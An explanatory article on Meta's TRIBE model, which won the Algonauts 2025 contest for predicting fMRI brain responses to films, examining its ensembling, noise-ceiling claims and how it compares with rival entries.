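A Pearson loss trains the network directly on the contest's measure. Smooth L1 and Huber losses square small errors but grow only in proportion to large ones, so a burst of scanner noise has less influence. The two are identical under the default settings of PyTorch, the software library TRIBE uses.

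The grid has 768 combinations. A thousand models drawn uniformly from it would cover about 560 of them, and the rest would repeat a combination with new seeds. About a third of the thousand models would have no modality dropout.

All 1,000 models used the same three feature extractors, which limits how different they could be. No model in the ensemble can use information that those features leave out.

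### Why averaging raises the correlation

Suppose again that a parcel's recorded signal over four images is 1, 2, 3, 4. One model predicts 2, 1, 4, 3, which has a correlation of 0.6 with the recording. Another predicts 1, 3, 2, 4, which has a correlation of 0.8. Their average is 1.5, 2, 3, 3.5, which has a correlation of 0.99. The first model wrongly predicts a fall between the first two images and between the last two, while the second wrongly predicts one between the middle two. Averaging cancels most of these errors but keeps the overall rise that both models predict.

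Real models make more similar errors, so they gain less. Take M models whose predictions all have correlation r with the recording and correlation c with one another, and scale each prediction to a variance of 1. Averaging leaves the covariance with the recording at r but reduces the variance of the prediction to c + (1 − c)/M. The correlation of the average with the recording is therefore

r / √(c + (1 − c)/M)

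If r is 0.20 and c is 0.9, averaging 15 models gives 0.210 and averaging 1,000 gives 0.211, so nearly all the benefit comes from the first 15. Making the models more different helps more. If c were 0.8, averaging 1,000 models would give 0.224. This is the reason to vary the settings as well as the seeds, although a setting that makes the models worse also lowers r.

Other teams' results are consistent with this. Gokce and colleagues scored 0.217 on the contest's unfamiliar films with one model and 0.227 with an ensemble of 15. The formula would give that gain if all 15 models were equally good and their predictions correlated with one another at about 0.91. Torrico Villanueva and colleagues averaged the best five of 49 models for each parcel of each person, which scored 0.011 higher than their best single model. The preprint gives no score for a single TRIBE model on the unfamiliar films,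 so it is unclear how much averaging improved TRIBE's result.

### How much weight each model received

D'Ascoli and colleagues did not give all models equal weight. For each parcel, they computed every model's correlation on the validation set and turned these scores into weights with a softmax, the function that also produces the attention shares in a transformer. The weight of model *m* in parcel *p* is

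w(*m*, *p*) = exp(s(*m*, *p*) / *T*) / Σₖ exp(s(*k*, *p*) / *T*)

where s(*m*, *p*) is the model's validation score in that parcel, the sum runs over all 1,000 models, and *T* is a number called the temperature, which they set to 0.3. The final prediction for the parcel is the weighted average of the models' predictions. A model that is good at visual areas but poor at language areas can therefore count for more in the former.

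The temperature controls how strongly the weights favour the best models. Near zero, the best model takes all the weight, while a very high temperature produces a plain average. Whether 0.3 is high or low depends on the scale of the scores. Here are the weights for three models with scores of 0.30, 0.28 and 0.20:

| Scores used in the softmax | Temperature | Model scoring 0.30 | Model scoring 0.28 | Model scoring 0.20 |
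|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw correlations | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Raw correlations | 0.01 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Scores rescaled to mean 0 and standard deviation 1 | 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.18 | 0.00 |

Neither the preprint nor Scotti and Tripathy's account of the method mentions rescaling, and the instructions for the public code don't describe the weighting. So d'Ascoli and colleagues probably used raw correlations, which would make the ensemble close to a plain average. If the 1,000 scores in a parcel were spread evenly between 0.20 and 0.30, the best model would get only 1.4 times the weight of the worst. Even a model scoring zero would get 37 percent of the weight of one scoring 0.30.

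With raw correlations, the separate weights for each parcel can't have made much difference, so most of the benefit must have come from averaging itself. Scotti and Tripathy nevertheless count these weights among TRIBE's key innovations.

Nearly equal weights may even have been an advantage, because they limited how much an unrepresentative validation set could hurt the ensemble. About 85 percent of the training material was *Friends*, so the validation set probably consisted mostly of *Friends* too, and the models that best predict responses to a sitcom may not be the best for a silent film. Torrico Villanueva and colleagues found that their own choice of validation films mattered. Their ensemble of the best five models scored 0.204 on the unfamiliar films when they picked the models using only *Life*, and 0.209 when they used both *Life* and *The Bourne Supremacy*. Averaging the best 20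 models instead of the best five raised the score to 0.212.

The different loss functions could also affect how much each model contributes to the average. Correlation ignores the size of predictions, so training with a Pearson loss doesn't correct it. If one model's predictions are several times larger than the others', they can dominate the average even without a higher softmax weight. The preprint doesn't mention putting the predictions on a common scale before averaging them.

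### Computing cost and public code

Extracting the features took 24 hours on 128 Nvidia V100 GPUs with 32 gigabytes of memory each, or 3,072 GPU-hours in total. The team had to do this only once for all 1,000 models.

Training took 24 hours on a single V100, according to the preprint. This must be the time for one model, although the preprint does not specify whether it covers one or all 1,000. Training 1,000 models in 24 hours would leave 86 seconds for each. A full run of 15 epochs involves about 5,300 updates to nearly a billion weights, and by a standard estimate of the arithmetic, completing it in 86 seconds would require more than ten times the V100's maximum speed.

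If every model took the full 24 hours, the ensemble needed 24,000 processor-hours, about eight times as many as the feature extraction. That would take nearly eight days on 128 V100s, though some models probably stopped early. For comparison, Torrico Villanueva and colleagues' standard model has 3.5 million weights and trains in under two minutes on one H100, a newer Nvidia processor.

The public code from Facebook Research has separate commands for a short test run, a search over settings and training an ensemble. The last two run on a computing cluster. Users need to get the contest data and access to Llama themselves, and the licence forbids commercial use. The repository's front page offers no trained models or stored predictions, so reproducing the winning entry requires extracting the features and training the ensemble again.

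## How accurate were the winning predictions?

TRIBE's ensemble scored 0.3195 on season 7 of *Friends* and 0.2146 on the six unfamiliar films, 0.005 ahead of the runner-up. The organisers' linear baseline scored 0.20 and 0.09, so TRIBE's score was 1.6 times as high on *Friends* and 2.4 times as high on the films. Both models scored lower on the films than on *Friends*, TRIBE by a third and the baseline by more than half.

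A single TRIBE model would have scored lower, though it is hard to say by how much. *MultiFlow* (2026), which presents a rival encoding model, reports a score of 0.267 on season 7 for a single retrained TRIBE network. But this version used ten AI models instead of three and averaged their features, whereas standard TRIBE joins them end to end. Its score probably understates what one original network could do. D'Ascoli and colleagues report about 0.31 for the standard model on their own validation sessions.

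### Scores by film and by person

D'Ascoli and colleagues give a separate score for each film and each person:

| Material | Subject 1 | Subject 2 | Subject 3 | Subject 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Friends*, season 7 | 0.3419 | 0.3239 | 0.3346 | 0.2775 | 0.3195 |
| *Pulp Fiction* | 0.2765 | 0.2611 | 0.2431 | 0.2610 | 0.2604 |
| *Princess Mononoke* | 0.2816 | 0.2507 | 0.2851 | 0.1623 | 0.2449 |
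| *Passe-partout* | 0.2763 | 0.2587 | 0.2370 | 0.1573 | 0.2323 |
| *World of Tomorrow* | 0.2210 | 0.1606 | 0.2196 | 0.1686 | 0.1924 |
| *Planet Earth* | 0.1483 | 0.2029 | 0.2331 | 0.1699 | 0.1886 |
| Charlie Chaplin | 0.2249 | 0.1289 | 0.2080 | 0.1128 | 0.1686 |
| Six unfamiliar films | 0.2381 | 0.2105 | 0.2377 | 0.1720 | 0.2146 |

TRIBE scored lowest on the Chaplin film, which Scholz and colleagues identify as *The Pawnshop*, but that score was still nearly twice the baseline's average over all six films.

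Similarity to the training material only partly explains how the films ranked. *Pulp Fiction*, a dialogue-heavy Hollywood film, came first, as expected from this similarity. But *Princess Mononoke* came second although the training set contained no animation, and *Planet Earth* came fifth despite another nature documentary in the set.

A low score on a film may reflect a weakness in the model, or the film may have held people's attention less, leaving more of the signal to stray thoughts that no model could predict. Separating the two explanations would require knowing how consistently each person responds to the same film on a second viewing. Gifford and colleagues mention second viewings for only two of the training films.

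TRIBE's averages for the four people range from 0.1720 to 0.2381. TRIBE's design probably didn't cause this spread, because all of the top five entries did worst on subject 5 and second worst on subject 2. The single model that Gokce and colleagues released in 2026 showed the same pattern, scoring 0.179 on subject 5 and 0.210 on subject 2. Head movement, drowsiness or a weaker blood response could all make a person's recordings harder to predict.

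Some of these causes must vary from session to session, because the ranking of the four subjects changes with the film. On *Pulp Fiction*, subject 5 scored about the same as subject 2 and higher than subject 3. Subject 1 had the best average but the worst score on *Planet Earth*.

### What a correlation of 0.21 means

The prediction accounts for 4.6 percent of the variance in a parcel's recorded signal when the correlation is 0.2146, and 10 percent when it is 0.3195, the *Friends* score.

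Another way to read these numbers is to ask how often the prediction and the recording fall on the same side of the parcel's average. If both follow a bell curve, the answer depends only on the correlation r:

share on the same side = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

Guessing would give 50 percent. On the unfamiliar films, the baseline's 0.09 gives 53 percent and TRIBE's 0.2146 gives 57 percent. TRIBE's 0.3195 on *Friends* gives 60 percent. For any single brain image, the prediction in a typical parcel is therefore only slightly better than guessing, but the relationship is clear over thousands of images. In the conference version of their paper, d'Ascoli and colleagues report that TRIBE predicted every one of the 1,000 parcels better than chance, after correcting for the number of tests.

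The preprint's opening figure gives a very different impression. In it, d'Ascoli and colleagues plot predicted and recorded activity for eight parcels and list correlations of 0.77 to 0.85 beside the curves. At a correlation of 0.8, the prediction accounts for 64 percent of the variance and correctly indicates whether activity is above or below average 80 percent of the time.

Those eight parcels all belong to subject 1, and the curves cover only the first five minutes of one held-out film, or about 200 brain images. Correlations vary more over short stretches than over long ones, so the best few of 1,000 parcels can have very high correlations over five minutes. Slow drifts in the signal can also inflate the correlations. For comparison, Scotti and Tripathy report that the best average score any team achieved in a single parcel was 0.63, by the third-placed team. The opening figure therefore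 shows TRIBE at its best, and the correlation for a typical parcel over a whole film is much closer to 0.2.

### The noise ceiling

A raw correlation isn't enough to judge a model. *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models* (Schoppe, Harper and colleagues, 2016) points out that a correlation of 0.5 could come from an excellent model of noisy data or a rather poor model of clean data. Researchers therefore estimate a noise ceiling, the correlation that a perfect model would reach given the noise in the recordings.

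Noise here means everything that differs between two viewings of the same film. In *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses*, Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues (2019) list sources such as breathing, measurement error, changes in attention, and the brain's adaptation to a repeated stimulus. Some of the noise is therefore brain activity that the film alone doesn't determine.

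Suppose that a parcel's signal is the sum of a response to the film, with variance S, and noise, with variance N. The response is the same at both viewings, while the noise at one viewing is unrelated to the noise at the other. The correlation between the two recordings is then

r = S / (S + N)

A perfect model would predict the response to the film exactly and none of the noise. As Lage-Castellanos and colleagues show, its correlation with a recording is the square root of the response's share of the total variance. For a recording of one viewing, this gives

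ceiling = √(S / (S + N)) = √r

Averaging the recordings of two viewings leaves the response unchanged but halves the variance of the noise, so the ceiling rises to

ceiling = √(S / (S + N/2)) = √(2 / (1 + 1/r))

For example, if S is 1 and N is 4, then r is 0.2. A perfect model would have a correlation of √(1/5), or 0.45, with a single recording and √(1/3), or 0.58, with the average of two recordings. It would correctly predict whether the response in a single recording was above or below its mean only 65 percent of the time.

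The correlation between two viewings, r, limits the share of variance a model can explain, so the ceiling on the model's own correlation is the square root of r. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (Maier, Gruaz and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work showing that researchers often mistake r itself for that ceiling. Torrico Villanueva and colleagues found that their baseline model's scores on *Life* were higher than r in most of the brain, and they rightly treat r as a conservative lower bound on the ceiling. If r is 0.2, the ceiling is about 0.45, so a model that scores 0.3 has beaten r but reached only two thirds of the ceiling.

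### Does TRIBE capture 54 percent of the explainable variance?

D'Ascoli and colleagues estimated r for each parcel from *Hidden Figures* and *Life*, the two films that each person saw twice, and calculated the ceiling as √(2/(1 + 1/r)). They then divided TRIBE's correlation by the ceiling to get the normalised correlation, which averaged 0.54 across parcels. They conclude that TRIBE "captures 54% of explainable variance on average".

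That conclusion doesn't follow, because 0.54 is a ratio of correlations, and a correlation has to be squared to give a share of variance. Schoppe and colleagues, whom d'Ascoli and colleagues cite for the method, square the normalised correlation to get the percentage of explainable variance. The square of 0.54 is 0.29, so TRIBE should account for about 29 percent of the explainable variance if the ceiling is right.

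However, the ceiling is probably too high for the recordings TRIBE had to match. The formula gives the limit for an average of two viewings. That suited the study by Schoppe and colleagues, who played each sound to ferrets 10 or 20 times and compared their models with each neuron's average response. *AVID* (2026), which presents an fMRI dataset on mental imagery, uses an equivalent formula for variance and labels it the ceiling for the mean of two repeats.

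D'Ascoli and colleagues don't mention averaging any recordings before they scored TRIBE. They define the score as a correlation across all brain images in the evaluation set. The 0.54 must come from their validation sessions, because the organisers kept the recordings for the contest films private. Those sessions were probably mostly *Friends*, which each person saw once. The right ceiling is then √r, which is lower, so TRIBE accounts for more than 29 percent of the explainable variance.

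How much higher depends on r, for which the preprint gives no average. The table shows what a normalised correlation of 0.54 would imply for several values:

| Correlation between viewings (r) | Ceiling for the average of two viewings | Ceiling for one viewing | Raw score that gives 0.54 | Share of explainable variance in one viewing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.17 | 56% |
| 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 53% |
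| 0.20 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.31 | 49% |
| 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 42% |

TRIBE's validation score of about 0.31 suggests a typical r of about 0.2 and a share of about 49 percent. So the two mistakes, not squaring the ratio and using a ceiling meant for averaged recordings, nearly cancel out. "About half" is probably a fair description of TRIBE's performance on familiar material, although the published reasoning doesn't support it.

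TRIBE probably captured a much smaller share of the explainable variance for the films that decided the contest. Nobody has shown that people responded to these films as consistently as to the two repeated films, but if they did, the one-viewing ceiling would again be about 0.45. TRIBE's score of 0.2146 would then correspond to about 23 percent of the explainable variance, and the baseline's 0.09 to about 4 percent.

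All these percentages are rough because they use typical values for the whole cortex, although r differs between parcels, and apply a ceiling from *Hidden Figures* and *Life* to scores on other material. The ceiling also comes from only two viewings, and *AVID* describes ceilings from two repetitions as "coarse repeatability diagnostics rather than precise performance upper bounds".

The ceiling may also be too low because brain responses can change between repeats. Maier and colleagues show that a common way of estimating the ceiling gives too low a value when this happens. Somebody watching *Hidden Figures* for the second time knows how it ends, and the formula counts any resulting change in brain activity as noise. TRIBE learned mostly from first viewings, so it could in principle predict some of this supposed noise. In that case, its true share of the explainable variance would be smaller.

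Finally, Lage-Castellanos and colleagues define the ceiling for a model with unlimited training data, so even a perfectly designed model might fall short of it after training on only 65 hours of data per person.

### Where predictions are strong and where they are weak

TRIBE's normalised scores are highest in the auditory and language areas, where d'Ascoli and colleagues describe them as near the noise ceiling. Their evidence is a brain map of subject 1, who had the highest contest score of the four subjects. They do not show whether scores in the same areas come as close to the ceiling in subject 5.

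Because of how the ceiling was chosen, even a perfect model can't reach 1 on this scale if the test recordings come from single viewings. The most it can reach is √((1 + r)/2), where r is the correlation between the two viewings in a parcel. When r is 0.5, that maximum is 0.87. Predictions for auditory areas that look close to the ceiling on the map may therefore have almost no room to improve, at least at the level of whole parcels.

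TRIBE probably predicts activity in auditory areas well partly because every participant hears the same soundtrack. The input to early visual areas depends on where a person is looking, and TRIBE has no information about eye movements. It also averages away most information about where things are in the picture, which is why d'Ascoli and colleagues expect weaker predictions in early visual areas.

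The baseline model from the fourth-placed entry, by Torrico Villanueva and colleagues, had related trouble with *Life*. It failed to beat even the plain correlation between viewings in the parts of the early visual cortex that represent the edges of the visual field and in the dorsal attention network, regions that help direct gaze and attention. Predictions based on the other three people's brain activity beat the model by an especially wide margin in the dorsal attention network. So the film drives a consistent response there, and the AI features, or the way the model used them, missed much of it. TRIBE may well share this weakness, since both models take their video features from V-JEPA 2, but d'Ascoli and colleagues did not run the same comparison.

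D'Ascoli and colleagues also describe TRIBE as "rather consistent across brain areas", because the normalised scores vary little between parcels. TRIBE therefore captures a similar fraction of what is predictable in each area, but its raw accuracy can still differ greatly. In a parcel where the two viewings correlate at only 0.02, their formula gives a ceiling of 0.20, so a raw score of 0.11 gives a normalised score of 0.54. In such parcels, a small error in the measured correlation can also change the normalised score considerably. If the true correlation were 0.04, the ceiling would be 0.28 and the same raw score would give a normalised score of only 0.39.

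### What parcels and four people leave untested

Each parcel's signal is an average over hundreds of voxels. If half of a parcel becomes more active when a face appears and the other half becomes less active by the same amount, the average doesn't change, so a model could miss both responses without lowering its score. D'Ascoli and colleagues think the averaging probably made the signal cleaner. If so, scores for individual voxels would be lower. The contest results don't show whether TRIBE would still beat its rivals at that resolution.

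Having only four participants also limits the result. In the conference version, d'Ascoli and colleagues give the winning score as 0.2146 ± 0.0312, and 0.0312 matches the standard deviation of the four participants' scores. If the four were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for the average person's score would run from about 0.16 to 0.26.

The four participants were not a random sample. They agreed to spend years being scanned, so they had far more practice at lying still than most participants in fMRI studies. The interval also applies only to people who each provide 65 hours of their own recordings for training, and few laboratories could collect that much.

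## Why did TRIBE finish ahead of the other teams?

D'Ascoli and colleagues credit TRIBE's accuracy to its design, including its transformer and training on several people at once. Scotti and Tripathy, two members of the fourth-placed team, reply that architecture "didn't really matter" and that ensembling decided the winner. Each account explains part of TRIBE's score, but no published experiment explains its 0.005 lead over the runner-up.

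### The final ranking

These are the top five scores on the six unfamiliar films, as d'Ascoli and colleagues report them:

| | 1st: Meta (TRIBE) | 2nd: NCG (VIBE) | 3rd: SDA | 4th: MedARC | 5th: CVIU-UARK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.2146 | 0.2096 | 0.2094 | 0.2085 | 0.2055 |
| Subject 1 | 0.2381 | 0.2353 | 0.2233 | 0.2295 | 0.2306 |
| Subject 2 | 0.2105 | 0.2046 | 0.2072 | 0.2003 | 0.2010 |
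| Subject 3 | 0.2377 | 0.2268 | 0.2271 | 0.2300 | 0.2240 |
| Subject 5 | 0.1720 | 0.1718 | 0.1798 | 0.1743 | 0.1662 |

TRIBE beat second place by 0.0049 before rounding, more than the 0.0042 between second and fifth. D'Ascoli and colleagues call this a substantial margin. However, the sixth-placed entry scored 0.1987, so the gap between fifth and sixth was larger than TRIBE's lead.

TRIBE had the best score for subjects 1, 2 and 3 but came third for subject 5, behind SDA and MedARC. More than half of its lead over NCG came from subject 3, and the two teams differed by only 0.0002 for subject 5. If the four subjects were a random sample, the 95 percent confidence interval for TRIBE's average lead over NCG would run from about −0.002 to 0.012. Because that range includes zero, another team could well have won with four different subjects.

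The six films counted equally, so an advantage of 0.03 on just one of them would have equalled TRIBE's whole lead. NCG had finished marginally ahead of TRIBE on season 7 of *Friends*, so whatever put TRIBE in front on the unfamiliar films did not help it on the familiar series.

### How the rival models worked

The leading teams all took features for picture, sound and language from pretrained models, combined them over time and predicted activity in each of the 1,000 parcels. They differed in which features they used and how they combined them.

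NCG, a team at the Max Planck Institute for Human Cognitive and Brain Sciences in Leipzig, used two transformers, as Schad, Dixit and colleagues (2025) describe in *VIBE*. The first combines features from different sources within each TR, and the second works across time. TRIBE instead concatenates the features from its three modalities and processes them with a single, larger transformer. VIBE also uses a subject embedding to distinguish the four people, while TRIBE has separate output weights for each person.

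VIBE's features were richer than TRIBE's. VIBE's language model, Qwen2.5, has 14 billion weights and processed the full transcript of each clip, including lines the viewer had not yet heard. Schad and colleagues added a manually written line that typically named the film and an instruction to focus on emotional content. They kept visual features for a three-by-three grid of positions instead of averaging over the whole frame. They also added features from a multilingual language model for the French-language *Passe-partout*.

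Meta's team trained 20 copies of the model that differed only in their random seeds. They then trained separate sets of copies for the visual areas and for the default mode network, a group of brain regions whose roles include following a story. These specialised sets added 0.003 to 0.004 to the score, mostly in the visual areas.

SDA, another team with members at the same institute, used recurrent networks, which process a sequence step by step and carry information from one step to the next. Eren, Kucukahmetler and Scherf (2025) describe the model in *Multimodal Recurrent Ensembles for Predicting Brain Responses to Naturalistic Movies (Algonauts 2025)*. It takes features from nine pretrained models and uses one recurrent network for each modality, running both forwards and backwards through the film. It then averages the networks' outputs, passes the result through another recurrent network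 and ends with a separate linear layer for each person.

Eren and colleagues also tried a training schedule modelled on the brain's hierarchy. At first, the visual and somatomotor (touch and movement) parcels carried 55 percent of the weight in the loss and all other parcels 45 percent. The weights then gradually became equal. The shift was small, and only 20 of the 100 models in the ensemble used it. On held-out films, this variant scored 0.265, the same as the best of the other four.

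MedARC, the Medical AI Research Center, entered the simplest model of the leading group. Torrico Villanueva and colleagues used five pretrained models and reduced the features from each to 192 numbers per TR. For each of these numbers, the model takes a weighted sum over 45 TRs, or 67 seconds of film, an operation called a convolution. It then adds up the results from the five sources:

z(*k*, *t*) = Σₘ Σⱼ w(*m*, *k*, *j*) x(*m*, *k*, *t* + *j*)

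Here x(*m*, *k*, *t*) is the *k*-th number from source *m* at time *t*, and *j* runs over the 45 TRs. The prediction for parcel *p* in person *s* is another weighted sum:

ŷ(*p*, *s*, *t*) = Σₖ [g(*p*, *k*) + h(*p*, *s*, *k*)] z(*k*, *t*)

All four people share the weights g, and h adds a correction for each person. Both steps are linear, so the model amounts to a linear encoding model with many delays and far fewer free weights than usual.

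The sixth-placed team, from the University of Chicago, treated the task as a kind of translation. *A Multimodal Sequence-to-Sequence Model for Cross-Subject Prediction* (He, Rosenberg and Leong, 2025) describes a later version of that entry. One transformer, the encoder, processes the film's features. A second, the decoder, predicts the brain images one after another, using each prediction as an input for the next. The encoder is the same for all four people, but parts of the decoder are specific to each person. In the later version, predicting sequences worked better than predicting each image separately, on both *Friends* and unfamiliar films.

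The Chicago entry finished 0.010 behind MedARC's much simpler model. The Chicago encoder, unlike MedARC's, cannot use later moments in the film. That restriction probably explains little of the gap, because lifting it in VIBE raised the score by only about 0.002. Weaker features may also have contributed. The later version of the Chicago entry uses a language model with half a billion weights, compared with 3 billion in TRIBE and MedARC and 14 billion in VIBE.

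### What removing the transformer shows

The main evidence for TRIBE's design comes from ablations, experiments that remove one part of a model and measure how much its score drops. On d'Ascoli and colleagues' own validation sessions, the standard model scored about 0.31. The score fell to 0.29 when they trained a separate model for each person and to 0.23 when they removed the transformer.

The TRIBE paper doesn't specify what, if anything, replaced the transformer. If nothing did, the features went almost directly to the subject layer. The ablated model would then have lost about 92 percent of its weights, nearly all its non-linear steps, and its only means of combining information across time. We can't tell from the 0.08 drop which of these losses mattered.

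Torrico Villanueva and colleagues ran an experiment that helps to separate them. They trained their linear model with convolutions of different lengths and tested it on material that they had kept out of the training set:

| Length of the convolution | *Friends*, season 6 | *Hidden Figures* | *Life* |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 0.146 | 0.098 |
| 9 TRs (13 seconds) | 0.282 | 0.230 | 0.177 |
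| 17 TRs (25 seconds) | 0.291 | 0.240 | 0.183 |
| 45 TRs (67 seconds) | 0.304 | 0.252 | 0.192 |

Removing the convolution lowered the score on *Friends* by 0.104, a larger drop than TRIBE's without its transformer. (TRIBE presumably kept its five-second shift in that test, which already corrects for most of the blood-flow delay.) Because a purely linear operation made up the whole 0.104, most of TRIBE's drop probably came from losing access to other moments in the film. Attention and non-linearity may also help, but measuring how much would require replacing the transformer with a convolution of similar reach and keeping the features the same. D'Ascoli and colleagues did not report such a test in the preprint.

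MedARC's choice of features also helps to explain how its linear model came within 0.007 of TRIBE's score. All of the entry's non-linear processing of the film took place inside pretrained models, and two of these, InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-Omni, are multimodal. If a parcel responds only when a smile accompanies a hostile line, a linear model can predict the response as long as one of its features already represents that combination. TRIBE's three extractors each process a single modality, so its own network has to learn such combinations from the brain recordings.

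Qwen2.5-Omni was the best single source of features, with a score of 0.276 on season 6, compared with 0.230 for Llama and 0.229 for V-JEPA 2. But removing it from the full set of five lowered the score by only 0.003, and removing InternVL3 lowered it by 0.004. Torrico Villanueva and colleagues did not report a score with both removed, which would have shown how much the linear model depends on features that already combine modalities.

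Eren and colleagues provide some evidence against the transformer as the reason TRIBE won. They tried one in their own pipeline and dropped it because it brought no meaningful gain, though they concede that leaving it out may partly explain why they didn't win.

The evidence for training on several people is more consistent. Torrico Villanueva and colleagues gained 0.010 on *Friends* and 0.013 on *Life* by training on all four people together. A study by He and colleagues also found that a shared encoder with some personal components beat both a fully shared model and separate models. However, the top four teams all trained on the four people together, and the runner-up, NCG, also used transformers, so these features can help explain why TRIBE beat the organisers' linear baseline, but not why it beat NCG.

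### Did ensembling decide the winner?

Scotti and Tripathy note that transformers, recurrent networks and a linear model all finished within a narrow range, and that every top team averaged several models. They think TRIBE finished first because its ensembling method was the most sophisticated. Their own team had the simplest architecture, so this conclusion favors their work, much as the preprint's emphasis on design favors Meta's.

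The teams used different features as well as different architectures, so their similar scores don't prove that architecture is unimportant. A team with a better network can still end up tied with another if its features are worse. A fair comparison would give every architecture the same features, which the contest didn't do.

The evidence that ensembling raises scores is much better. The table includes MIRAGE, the 2026 model by Gokce and colleagues:

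| Entry | Models averaged | Test material | Gain over a single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIBE | 1,000 | Unfamiliar films | Not reported |
| VIBE | 20 per set | *Friends*, season 7 | 0.011 to 0.012 |
| SDA | 100 | Held-out training films | 0.005 to 0.006 |
| MedARC | Best 5 of 49 for each parcel | Unfamiliar films | 0.006 or 0.011, depending on the single model |
| MIRAGE | 15 | Unfamiliar films | 0.010 |

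Gains of this size matter because five teams finished within 0.009 of one another. MedARC's default model scored 0.203 by itself on the unfamiliar films, which is striking for a single linear model but would have put the team fifth instead of fourth.

But NCG used an ensemble too, so ensembling explains TRIBE's lead only if TRIBE gained more from it. TRIBE's larger number of models can't have made much difference, because nearly all the benefit of averaging similar models comes from the first 15 or so.

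The way TRIBE weighted its models probably doesn't explain its win either. Its weights were probably close to equal, and Schad and colleagues found that weighting models by their correlations did no better than a plain average. Two more elaborate ways of combining them, stacking and gradient boosting, didn't help either. MedARC's ensemble even improved when the team selected its models less strictly.

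A more plausible explanation is that TRIBE's ensemble was more varied. NCG's models within each set had identical settings, while d'Ascoli and colleagues varied the loss function, the layers and other settings. If each model scored 0.20 and this variety lowered the correlation between their predictions from 0.90 to 0.86, the ensemble would gain about 0.005, which is TRIBE's entire lead. On season 7 of *Friends*, though, TRIBE's ensemble did no better than NCG's. Variety may help more on unfamiliar films, where models with different settings are more likely to make different errors, but the preprint doesn't test this.

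Nobody has published a comparison of single models from the leading entries, which would show how much of TRIBE's lead existed before averaging. Of the top four teams, only MedARC reported a single model's score on the unfamiliar films. The other three reported single-model results on different validation data. TRIBE's results came from a tenth of the recording sessions, and SDA's came from the four training films.

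Even that comparison would not fully answer the question, because the best single model does not always make the best ensemble. Eren and colleagues found that gradually changing the learning rate during training made their individual models considerably better, but an ensemble of models trained with a fixed, fairly high learning rate beat an ensemble of the improved ones. They suspect the fixed rate made the models more varied.

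### The improvements that came too late

Scotti and Tripathy support their argument with two scores that didn't count in the contest, 0.2125 and 0.2117. They credit 0.2125 to two different teams. In one passage they describe it as the score of a submission that Eren's team, which they place second, failed to upload in time, and in another as VIBE's final score.

The teams' own reports show that 0.2125 is VIBE's score. Schad and colleagues report it for a revised version of VIBE, alongside the official 0.2096 that placed them second. Eren and colleagues report only 0.2094 and third place.

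Schad and colleagues reached the 0.2125 score after the contest by fixing some minor bugs in their code and adding their most effective techniques from the second phase to the pipeline from the first. Scotti and Tripathy attribute the improvement entirely to better ensembling, but Schad and colleagues' account doesn't support that.

The other score, 0.2117, did come from ensembling. Torrico Villanueva and colleagues got it by averaging 20 models for each parcel instead of five. It would have lifted MedARC from fourth place to second, and Scotti and Tripathy say one more hour would have been enough to submit it.

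MedARC found another late improvement by exploiting the contest website's separate scores for each film. The team combined its best past submission for each film, which raised its average from 0.2085 to 0.2105. The rules allowed this, but Torrico Villanueva and colleagues acknowledge that it partly defeats the purpose of finding one model that works on everything.

TRIBE would still have beaten the revised VIBE by 0.002 and MedARC's larger ensemble by 0.003. Its rivals also had the benefit of hindsight, while TRIBE's score of 0.2146 dates from 10 July, three days before the contest closed. The late scores show that the order from second to fourth depended largely on final refinements, but not that the same was true of first place.

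### A single model for all modalities

One of TRIBE's more distinctive choices was to use separate specialist models for text, sound and video. MIRAGE, which Gokce and colleagues at the Swiss university EPFL released in May 2026, instead takes all its features from Qwen3-Omni, a model that processes video, sound and text together. Qwen3-Omni is a successor to the Qwen2.5-Omni model that MedARC and NCG used.

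MIRAGE also has an attention module for each modality that weights the 48 layers of its pretrained model, Qwen3-Omni, moment by moment, whereas TRIBE averages fixed groups of layers. The rest of MIRAGE resembles TRIBE, with a transformer that all four people share and a linear layer for each person.

| Model | *Friends*, season 7 | Six unfamiliar films |
|---|---|---|
| TRIBE, 1,000 models | 0.3195 | 0.2146 |
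| Revised VIBE, 20 models per set | 0.3225 | 0.2125 |
| MIRAGE, one model | 0.310 | 0.217 |
| MIRAGE, 15 models | 0.323 | 0.227 |

A single MIRAGE model scored slightly higher than TRIBE's ensemble on the unfamiliar films, though lower on *Friends*. An ensemble of 15 MIRAGE models beat TRIBE by 0.012 on the unfamiliar films, more than twice TRIBE's lead in the contest. Gokce and colleagues called this the best result to date on those films.

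Their controlled comparisons are more informative about design than the ranking is. They tested native fusion, in which a multimodal model processes all the streams together, against post-hoc fusion, in which the model processes each stream separately and the features are combined afterwards. Native fusion consistently gave better predictions with more than one pretrained model, whether the rest of the encoding model was a simple linear one or the full MIRAGE network.

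This weakens one of the arguments behind TRIBE's design. D'Ascoli and colleagues avoided multimodal extractors partly because such models might combine the senses quite differently from the brain. Evidently the combinations these models learn still help predict brain activity.

The comparison does not prove that TRIBE should have used one multimodal model instead of three specialists, because a multimodal model that receives only sound may be worse at sound than a dedicated audio model. Schad and colleagues used features from both multimodal and specialist models in VIBE. A single layer of Qwen2.5-Omni scored about 0.26 on season 7 by itself, but adding the multimodal features to the specialist ones made no significant difference on *Friends* and only a marginal one on the unfamiliar films.

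Gokce and colleagues also compared MIRAGE with a linear model that used the same features, a control that TRIBE's transformer ablation lacks. They attribute the difference to the learned network and map the parcels where it improves the predictions. On this evidence, the claim that "architecture didn't really matter" is too strong, although the choice between several reasonable architectures may well have mattered little in 2025.

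### The leaderboard since the contest

The contest website kept accepting predictions after the prizes were awarded, and other entries have since overtaken MIRAGE. *The Platonic brain bridge hypothesis* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the post-challenge leaderboard from 10 November 2026, which had 27 entries. The paper's own entry was first with 0.2551, 19 percent higher than TRIBE's score, and the next two scored 0.2533 and 0.2513.

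Zhang and colleagues describe surprisingly conventional components. They used ridge regression to predict activity in each parcel of each person's brain from the internal layers of a multimodal model, with delays of two to five TRs. They repeated this with many multimodal models, including several versions of Qwen-Omni, and combined the predictions using weights that vary by person, hemisphere and which of seven large brain networks is being predicted.

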